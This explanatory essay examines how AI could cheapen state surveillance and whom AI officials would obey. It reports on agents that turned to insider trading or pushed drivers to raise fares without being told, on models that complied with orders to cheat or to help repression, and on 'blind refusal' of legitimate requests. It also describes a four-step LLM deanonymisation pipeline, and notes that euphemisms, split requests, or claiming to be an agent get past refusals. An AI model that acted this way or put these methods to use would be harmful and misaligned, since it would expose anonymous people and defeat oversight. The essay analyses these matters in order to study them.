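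Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about how they used AI, partly redacted to protect the scientists' identities. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research. As far as the researchers could tell, it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, but they had to judge the matches by hand, so the true success rate is uncertain.

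A second method works on a larger scale. It has four steps:

1. A model extracts revealing details from each person's posts, such as interests, jobs and places.
2. Software turns these details into lists of numbers and searches for the most similar profiles.
3. A cheap model picks the likeliest match from the top 100, and a more expensive model checks that one.
4. The system gives each match a confidence score and discards those below a threshold.

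Lermen and colleagues used this to try to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With a threshold strict enough that 99 percent of its answers were right, the system found 45 percent of the matches. An older technique, developed to identify people from their film ratings, found 0.1 percent.

The third step matters for the cost of review because without it, the system found only 4 percent of the matches at the same level of accuracy. So AI can do some of the checking as well as the first search, if the evidence is already in the data. Using the expensive model on only one candidate per person also keeps costs down.

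The success rate depends heavily on how much people have written. In another test, the system tried to link film fans' posts in different parts of Reddit, a discussion site. At 90 percent accuracy, it identified 3 percent of those who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These results probably overstate what a government could achieve against careful opponents. People who link an account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and they may reveal more about themselves than anonymous users do, even after a model has removed their names. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training. Lermen and colleagues accept that success rates may be lower for ordinary anonymous users. They are more confident that wrong guesses would remain rare, because they see no reason why a system that can abstain when uncertain would make more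 of them with other users.

People are only somewhat harder to find in a larger pool of candidates. At 90 percent accuracy, the system found 68 percent of people when there were 1,000 candidates and 55 percent when there were 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project about 27 percent with 100 million. This is a long extrapolation from a forum of technology enthusiasts, but a government would find it useful to identify even a tenth of its anonymous critics for a few dollars each.

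Running the first method on a million anonymous accounts would cost a government $1 million to $4 million. If the success rate were the same as on Hacker News, the search would correctly identify about 670,000 people and wrongly name 74,000. Having an officer spend an hour checking each named person would cost another $37 million, at least nine times as much as the search. A stricter threshold or a second AI check would reduce that expense, and a government that didn't mind harassing the wrong people could skip the officers' checks.

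### Why China still uses so many people

The best evidence that surveillance remains expensive comes from China. Pei's *The Sentinel State* (2024) describes the Chinese system as relying mainly on people, with technology in support. He pieced the evidence together from local government yearbooks, some of which contain details their compilers probably didn't mean to reveal.

At first sight, staffing figures suggest that AI does make surveillance cheaper. In an interview with Kuo (2024), *‘The Sentinel State’*, Pei says that China would need 8.4 million secret police to match the Stasi relative to population. He estimates that the main domestic security agency has about 100,000 members, which would make it about one-eightieth the size of the Stasi per head.

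But people who are not on its payroll do much of the agency's work. Pei calls this "distributed surveillance". Universities, state-owned companies and neighbourhood committees have to watch people, and many of them pay for their own security staff, so part of the cost never appears in a police budget.

Pei told China Leadership Monitor that China's informants probably make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, not counting the more specialised ones whom the police recruit. That is close to East Germany's 1.2 percent, even though China also has cameras and phone tracking. Most informants are unpaid. Only about 3 percent of what they report concerns dissidents and other supposed enemies, and the rest is about what is going on in society.

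There are also grid attendants, who each patrol an area of about 1,000 people and report problems through a phone app. Covering the whole country would take about 1.4 million of them. Pei describes the scheme as a work in progress, partly because local governments have to pay the attendants.

The most intensive work is monitoring people on official watchlists, whose whereabouts local officials and informants have to check. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, the authorities may assign five people to watch a single target. At that rate, watching 10,000 targets would take 50,000 people.

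Pei argues that technology doesn't easily replace informants. Cameras have trouble recognising someone in a mask and hat, and the police can't track a phone wrapped in aluminium foil. It is harder to avoid a colleague or taxi driver who might be an informant. The equipment is also expensive to maintain, because China is dusty and facial-recognition cameras stop working properly when dirty. Local governments pay about 85 percent of China's domestic security spending, and many are short of money.

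Pei estimates that between 7.3 and 12.7 million people are on the two main watchlists, a little under 1 percent of the population. He thinks the system could be overwhelmed if an economic slump pushed another 1 percent into protest. AI might read the messages of those extra 14 million people for a modest sum, but it could not visit them at home.

Pei argues that technology has made China's surveillance workforce more effective but hasn't made it unnecessary. He considers China's system much more powerful than the Stasi, and notes that when someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai and turns on their phone, the Shanghai police know where they are. *AI-tocracy* found a modest reduction in police hiring after departments bought facial recognition. This suggests that the technology has replaced some officers, but it fits Pei's view that the system still depends on people.

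Pei's evidence has two weaknesses as a guide to the future. Most of it predates language models that can read messages and investigate people on their own, and his examples of easy evasion involve single devices. An AI agent that compared several sources might flag someone whose phone vanished every Sunday afternoon. Pei also acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works, because the details are secret. Boasts in yearbooks about recruiting informants may make human work look more important than it would in the classified records.

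### Cheap punishments and expensive ones

Once a system has identified someone, the cost depends on what the government does to them. Schneier and his co-author Jon Penney, a legal scholar, imagine cameras that detect littering or jaywalking and fine people immediately, instead of sending a ticket weeks later as speed cameras do. They also describe a Chinese man, Lao Duan, whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a major intersection, and an electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number and a message calling him untrustworthy.

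A government can punish people without arresting them, at almost no cost per person, by freezing their bank accounts or blocking their train tickets. Officials in Henan did something similar when they used health codes to restrict depositors' movements. These punishments work well against people who need a bank or a phone, which now means most of the population. Detention still requires guards, buildings and food, and AI doesn't make any of them much cheaper.

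The state also saves money when people restrain themselves. Schneier and Penney argue that constant observation makes people conform and avoid risky ideas, so they need less policing. One reader of their essay objected that a government wouldn't necessarily fine everyone at once, because unpredictable punishment has a stronger effect on behaviour. It would also be cheaper, since a government could read everything and punish one offender in a hundred, without people knowing who would be next, for 1 percent of the enforcement costs.

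This only works while most people are willing to comply. Pei says the protests against China's Covid lockdowns in 2022 caught the government by surprise partly because they began on a Saturday. Many officials were off duty, those in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing, and the authorities lost the first 24 hours, when a crackdown would have been most effective. A cheaper way to read posts would not have shortened that delay. AI could have done so only if the leadership had let it decide what to do, or had given local officials more freedom to act on its warnings.

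AI therefore saves the most when a government wants to monitor everyone but act against only a few people, or when software can carry out the action itself. A campaign to detain a large minority, as in Xinjiang, would still need a great many officials.

### Can citizens watch the state as cheaply?

Barak argues in his Windows on Theory post that if reading has become cheap, people outside the government should benefit too. He also wants developers to use AI to strengthen individuals' privacy, including through encryption, and says this work is urgent and not yet done.

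The police search log from Norfolk, Virginia, where nobody noticed the "la la la la" entries, illustrates what he might mean. If each of its 230,000 entries took 100 tokens, an AI model could read the whole log for $2.30 at Patel's price. Even if a better model cost a hundred times as much, a local newspaper could afford it. The newspaper could use the model to look for officers who searched for the same car at night, or for searches that increased before a protest.

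Patel hoped to find this kind of symmetry but doubts that it exists. He thinks AI amplifies whatever power people already have, and the government starts with a monopoly on violence. The government could add a workforce that never questions orders, while a citizen with the same model would still have no police force.

His argument about enforcement is persuasive, but the inequality begins earlier, with access to records. A police department can order a phone company to hand over records, or buy them. A journalist who wants the department's search log may have to sue for it, and the department can delay its release or redact the interesting parts. The newspaper's model could read the Norfolk log just as well, but only if the city released it.

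Cheap identification tools raise a similar problem. Lermen and colleagues emphasise that anyone with moderate resources could use them. They might help a reporter find the official behind an anonymous smear campaign, but they would help a stalker just as much. The defences are weak, because people use forums to write the very posts that give them away. Websites could limit bulk downloads, and AI companies could try to refuse requests to identify people. But each step, such as summarising a profile or ranking a list, looks harmless on its own, and Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies could reliably block the whole process.

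Another reader of Schneier and Penney's essay suggested a rule he called two-way transparency. Anyone who looked up a person's movements without asking a judge would have to let that person see the searcher's movements too. This might make a police officer hesitate before searching for his ex-girlfriend, but it would do little to restrain a government that kept its searches secret. Lawmakers would also have to impose the rule on the agencies whose records it would open.

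AI is likely to make public oversight much cheaper where the law already requires the government to release records and courts will act on what people find. Elsewhere, a citizen who used AI to prove that the police were tracking opposition candidates might have nobody to take the evidence to, and the police could use the same model to identify her quickly.

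## Whom would AI officials obey, and could outsiders check?

A newspaper and a police force can use the same model to search each other's records, so a lot depends on what the model will refuse to do. Replacing human officials with AI might restrain a ruler if the AI refused wrongful orders more often than the officials do, but if it refused them less often, he would gain power with each replacement. Researchers have begun to measure such refusals, though mostly in experiments with very small sums of money or by typing questions into a chatbot.

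### Cheating for a few cents

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how people and machines respond to orders to cheat. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported each result. They were paid for each report, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Honest reporting earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

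In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report dice rolls for them. The researchers gave these instructions to AI models and to 975 other people, whom they paid to comply. In a similar experiment about tax, people declared income they had just earned, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two experiments, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models carried out about 95 percent in the dice task and 60 percent in the tax task.

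Three of the four models still cheated in most cases after being reminded that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. In the dice task, the only warning that worked well on all four was an explicit ban on misreporting rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A government's AI staff would need a similarly explicit ban for every kind of abuse, and someone would need the authority to add those bans to the ruler's orders.

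These rates are a poor guide to how often agents would obey in a police state. The human agents risked a few cents by refusing, whereas an official may risk his job or freedom, so real officials probably obey more often. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are also several generations old.

The findings about the people giving orders may stay valid for longer. When 597 participants did the dice task in different ways, 95 percent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. The figure was about 75 percent among those who wrote exact rules for a machine, and about 15 percent among those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let them get the machine to cheat without telling it to lie. A minister could similarly tell his AI staff to reduce unrest by a fifth and let them work out whom to arrest.

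### What newer models refuse

The best models refused far more by March 2026. That month, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent. The models complied somewhat more when requests used euphemisms, and all five almost always helped with routine programming jobs on software that had an openly repressive purpose.

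Hall used AI models as graders and had not yet compared their scores with human ratings, so small differences between models mean little. But the very large difference between Claude and DeepSeek on direct requests suggests that refusal depends heavily on developers' choices.

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 576 requests for help in shifting power. Some users wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone else, some wanted to reduce another party's power, and some wanted to take another party's power for themselves.

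| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| Take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

Taking power from someone can be fair, as when an employee seeks a promotion that displaces her boss, so a low refusal rate isn't always bad. It is more worrying that the models gave substantial help in most of the cases where a whole society would lose power. Average refusal rates across all the requests, including some that shifted no power, ranged from about 1 percent to 35 percent, depending on the model.

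Martorell and colleagues used single messages that specified no method, and they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The models might refuse more if allowed to reason first, or less if given the same plan in small pieces.

In another test, the odds of refusal for requests that shifted power roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. That could slow a ruler whose orders reach AI staff through other AI agents, though he might get around it by having those agents write in his name.

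Refusal rates can also make a model look safer than it is. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) warns that a response may use the language of refusal and still give substantial practical help with surveillance. It adds that surveillance requests may sound like ordinary engineering or data analysis, so filters trained on openly harmful language may miss them.

### When a wrongful order looks like ordinary work

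An AI agent that is willing to refuse an order can still see no reason to. In Barak's tax agency example, each agent sees one taxpayer's file and doesn't know that the head of the agency chose the names for political reasons. Hall's programming tests suggest that models may miss the purpose of their work even when they have evidence of it.

Barak's Windows on Theory post offers a partial answer. Safeguards don't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because surveillance on that scale involves so many requests. Suppose that an agency gives its AI staff 5,000 improper orders, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one alarm is:

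1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent

This works well if improper orders look different from proper ones. An order to identify the person behind an anonymous account that criticised the president is suspicious by itself, and 5,000 such orders would be hard to miss. But a political audit can look just like an honest one. If the agency ran 5,000 political audits and a million honest ones, and both kinds set off the alarm at the same rate, reviewers would get about five alarms from political audits and 1,000 from honest ones, with no way to tell them apart.

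Finding the political audits would require the whole list of names, which neither the agents nor a filter that checks one request at a time would have. Giving every agent access to all the agency's files might help, but it would also undo much of the privacy that automation was supposed to provide.

### Refusing the wrong person

A model's refusals protect the public only if it refuses people who abuse power. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They were also more cautious about requests to organise people than about requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

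Liu and colleagues note that this pattern resembles Chinese censorship, which other researchers have found targets collective action more than criticism. They do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, since models from different countries also differ in training data and design.

American models may have a milder version of the problem. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) report in *Blind Refusal* that safety-trained models refuse to help users get around rules even when those rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. In a post about the paper, also titled *Blind Refusal* (Philosophy of Computing, 2026), they connect this finding to Hall's results. If both findings are right, a model might help an agency maintain a system for scoring citizens but refuse to help a citizen avoid being scored.

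Developers have a reason for this caution. A tax cheat, like a dissident, may say that the law is unjust, and a model with access to only one conversation can't easily distinguish the two.

### Whose instructions should come first?

Patel asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast when an AI system should defer to its user, the company that made it, the law, or its own sense of right and wrong. It could also defer to the elected government.

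Obeying the user is the simplest rule and suits most everyday work, but it would also let a police chief use the AI to stalk his ex-wife. Developers therefore limit what users can ask for. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how each company wants its models to behave, both rank sources of instructions. Roughly, the developer's rules come first, then those of the business that has built a product on the model, and then the user's wishes. As Martorell and colleagues note, Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation.

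The objection to obeying the developer is that a few executives would then control everyone's AI officials. Anthropic tries to address this by telling Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate power grab even if Anthropic asks, but Anthropic could change that rule.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues for obeying the government. It says that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a profit-seeking company should not be able to veto lawful operations. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But elected leaders can also abuse their power, and Patel doesn't accept that anyone has a duty to help a leader who wants to punish people for their politics.

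One alternative is to put the law above anyone's orders. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues have proposed "law-following AI", agents designed to refuse illegal orders, even from their principals. Such an agent could refuse a president's illegal order without imposing its developer's politics on him.

But the law may allow too much, or officials may interpret it in secret. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The NSA argued that every phone record in America was relevant because some might one day prove useful, and a secret court approved the programme for years. An AI agent that followed the government's legal advice would have helped collect the records, while one that interpreted the law for itself would have been acting as a judge.

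Patel also sees value in AI with robust morals of its own. His example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at a nuclear early-warning station. When his equipment showed five incoming American missiles, Petrov judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not reporting it. An AI officer trained only to follow protocol would have reported the missiles.

But Patel concedes that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", and an AI officer with bad judgement might ignore a real attack. He likes a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies write different constitutions and let users choose among them. But governments would get to choose too, and a ruler would probably pick the constitution that restricted him least.

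Putting the law first seems the best of these options where courts are independent and the rules are public, because no single person can rewrite the law quickly. It offers much less protection where the ruler writes the law and appoints the judges.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has already clashed with one supplier, Anthropic, over these questions. Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. By Anthropic's account, given in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 on using Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans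 and on lethal autonomous warfare.

The government did not want either ban. Patel, who criticised its later actions, thinks it could reasonably have refused to buy on those terms. He imagines Elon Musk selling satellite internet to the military while reserving the right to cut it off if Musk decided that Congress had not authorised a war, a power no army wants a contractor to have.

The government went much further than refusing to buy from Anthropic. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Federal judge Rita Lin summarised these actions in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*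 (2026) and called the government's record justifying them "slim".

Because the department relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin ruled in August that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, and she struck down one of the two designations.

The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. At the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company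 might alter the model to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her distinction matters for any future AI workforce because a buyer can decide whether to accept a restriction that the seller announces, while a hidden one could disrupt an operation already under way.

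On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

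The September ruling leaves other federal agencies free to buy Claude and doesn't require AI to obey the president. But for now the Pentagon can exclude a company partly because its model refuses certain tasks. By September, before the courts had finished, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to the title of Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

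### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, the day the government first acted against Anthropic. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI thought the military needed good AI and hoped to calm relations between the government and AI companies. It also asked the government to offer every company the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

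The contract, like the terms Anthropic had rejected, allows the department to use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI argued that it had better ways to enforce its limits. The models run on cloud servers, OpenAI controls the filters around them, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances help oversee the work.

The first version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraint. After criticism, OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March, which says the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The limit covers personal data the government buys. The Pentagon also said that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a separate agreement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address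 surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that the two sides had not formally signed the revision as of 3 March.

The new wording is clearly better, but the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument. An analyst searching for foreign spies might collect thousands of Americans' messages and say he had not intended to. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objects that American governments have stretched the meaning of "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance before. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not weaken it. But the published clause of 2 March says "applicable laws" without specifying a date.

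OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government breaks it. That power is real, but the company's executives may hesitate to use it after seeing what happened to Anthropic, which had only refused to change its terms.

Barak thinks critics have focused too much on the agreement's wording and that the real test will be the safeguards OpenAI builds. He also notes that the agreement does not involve domestic agencies such as the FBI. He admits that abuse is harder to detect when outsiders can't inspect classified work. His colleague Noam Brown said people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, TechRadar reported.

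### Switching to a model that obeys

Even if every leading company refused to help with mass surveillance, a government could wait for an openly available model that can do the job. Patel expects that by 2028 some open model will be good enough to describe what a camera feed shows. A government that runs a model on its own computers doesn't need the developer's permission for each use, and the developer can't cut off its access.

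A government might not need to do much to make an AI model obey. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, complied with nearly four-fifths of Hall's direct requests. Engineers who have a copy of a stricter model can retrain it to refuse less.

Refusal by the leading companies can still delay a ruler who wants to replace most of his officials, because he would probably need a model close to the best available. A weaker one may be good enough to read number plates but too unreliable to run a tax agency. Companies that refuse can also draw public attention to what the government wants. But Patel notes that the government can pressure them in many ways. It controls permits for new power stations, enforces competition law, and gives contracts to the firms that supply AI companies with chips and money.

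Competition between suppliers may make this easier. In an additional experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent after seeing its past reports preferred a dishonest one, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A government with six suppliers can likewise test all six systems and choose the one that objects least.

### Loyalties that nobody announced

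The buyer also may not know whom a model obeys, because it could have a secret loyalty to an executive at the company that made it, a rogue employee or a foreign intruder. A president might discover only during a crisis that the AI army he bought takes orders from the company executive who sold it to him.

An auditor can look for some hidden loyalties by changing only one detail of a request, as Liu and colleagues did with place names. If a model will investigate a minister's rivals but not the minister, something is wrong. The same method can uncover biases that nobody seems to have planned. Martorell and colleagues found that models were slightly more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. Both American and Chinese models showed this bias, so it doesn't seem to be something one country planted deliberately.

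The method works only if the auditor changes the right detail. Thousands of tests could miss a hidden loyalty that affects the model's behavior only in rare circumstances. An auditor who finds a bias also has to work out whether someone put it there on purpose or the model learned it from its training data.

Hall raises a more basic difficulty. Outsiders test the public version of a model, but the head of an AI company might be able to change the model for himself or for a favoured customer. An outside audit would therefore have to confirm that the government was running the same version that the auditor had tested. This is technically feasible, because software can compute a short fingerprint of a file, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file, but the auditor would still need permission to enter the building where the model runs.

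### Who could remove the safeguards?

People who worry about AI-enabled coups and people who want governments to use more AI often recommend similar checks. Each check would make abuse harder, but someone could remove it.

| Check | What it might catch | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Hidden loyalties and political bias, if auditors think of the right tests | The government, by classifying the system, or the developer, by refusing access where no law requires it |
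| Several suppliers | One company's hidden loyalty, because another company's model could check the work | The government, by dropping suppliers whose models refuse orders |
| Published rules | Differences between what a developer promises and what its model does | The developer, by rewriting the rules or giving officials a different version |
| Shared access to AI for courts, legislators and the opposition | Patterns across many cases, such as a political list of tax audits | The government, by withholding records, or the developer, by limiting access |
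| The supplier's own filters and staff | Uses that break the contract | The supplier, under pressure, or the government, by running another model itself |

OpenAI told California's governor in October 2026 that it supported annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI has also promised tools to help official overseers review how governments use AI in national security. The overseers would keep control of the evidence, and only authorised government officials would see it.

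That might be enough if the overseers belonged to an opposition-led committee or an independent court. But if they owed their jobs to the president, the tools would let one part of his government check another. A journalist would learn nothing from the tools unless an overseer was willing to speak publicly.

A determined president could easily remove any one of these checks, but he would need many people's help to remove them all. He would have to persuade a developer to change its rules, get a court to accept new secrecy, and drop the suppliers that objected. Each step would give someone a chance to refuse or alert the press. Good safeguards could therefore restore some of the need for human cooperation that rulers lose when they replace their officials with AI.

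However, the safeguards would have to be in place before the tax agency and the police were automated, because a president could do a great deal with them while a court case was pending. Anthropic has been in court since March 2026 over two restrictions in one contract, and part of the case was still undecided in November.

### Agents that went beyond their orders

People debating whom AI should obey assume that developers can make it obey someone. The behaviour of existing software gives some reason to doubt this.

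Köbis and colleagues cite research in which AI agents trying to make a profit turned to insider trading without anyone telling them to. They also mention profit-maximising ride-sharing software that urged drivers to move elsewhere so that fares would surge.

In both cases, the software behaved like an overzealous employee who cuts corners to meet a target. Neither case suggests loyalty to a rival or a wish for political power. Trading and ride-sharing may be a poor guide to how an AI clerk would behave, and developers might fix the problem before any government gives AI staff real authority.

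Overzealous staff are dangerous in a surveillance state. If a minister tells an AI agent to prevent protests, it might search records a court had put off limits, or restrict people nobody had told it to restrict. The minister might be pleased with the results and never ask how the agent got them.
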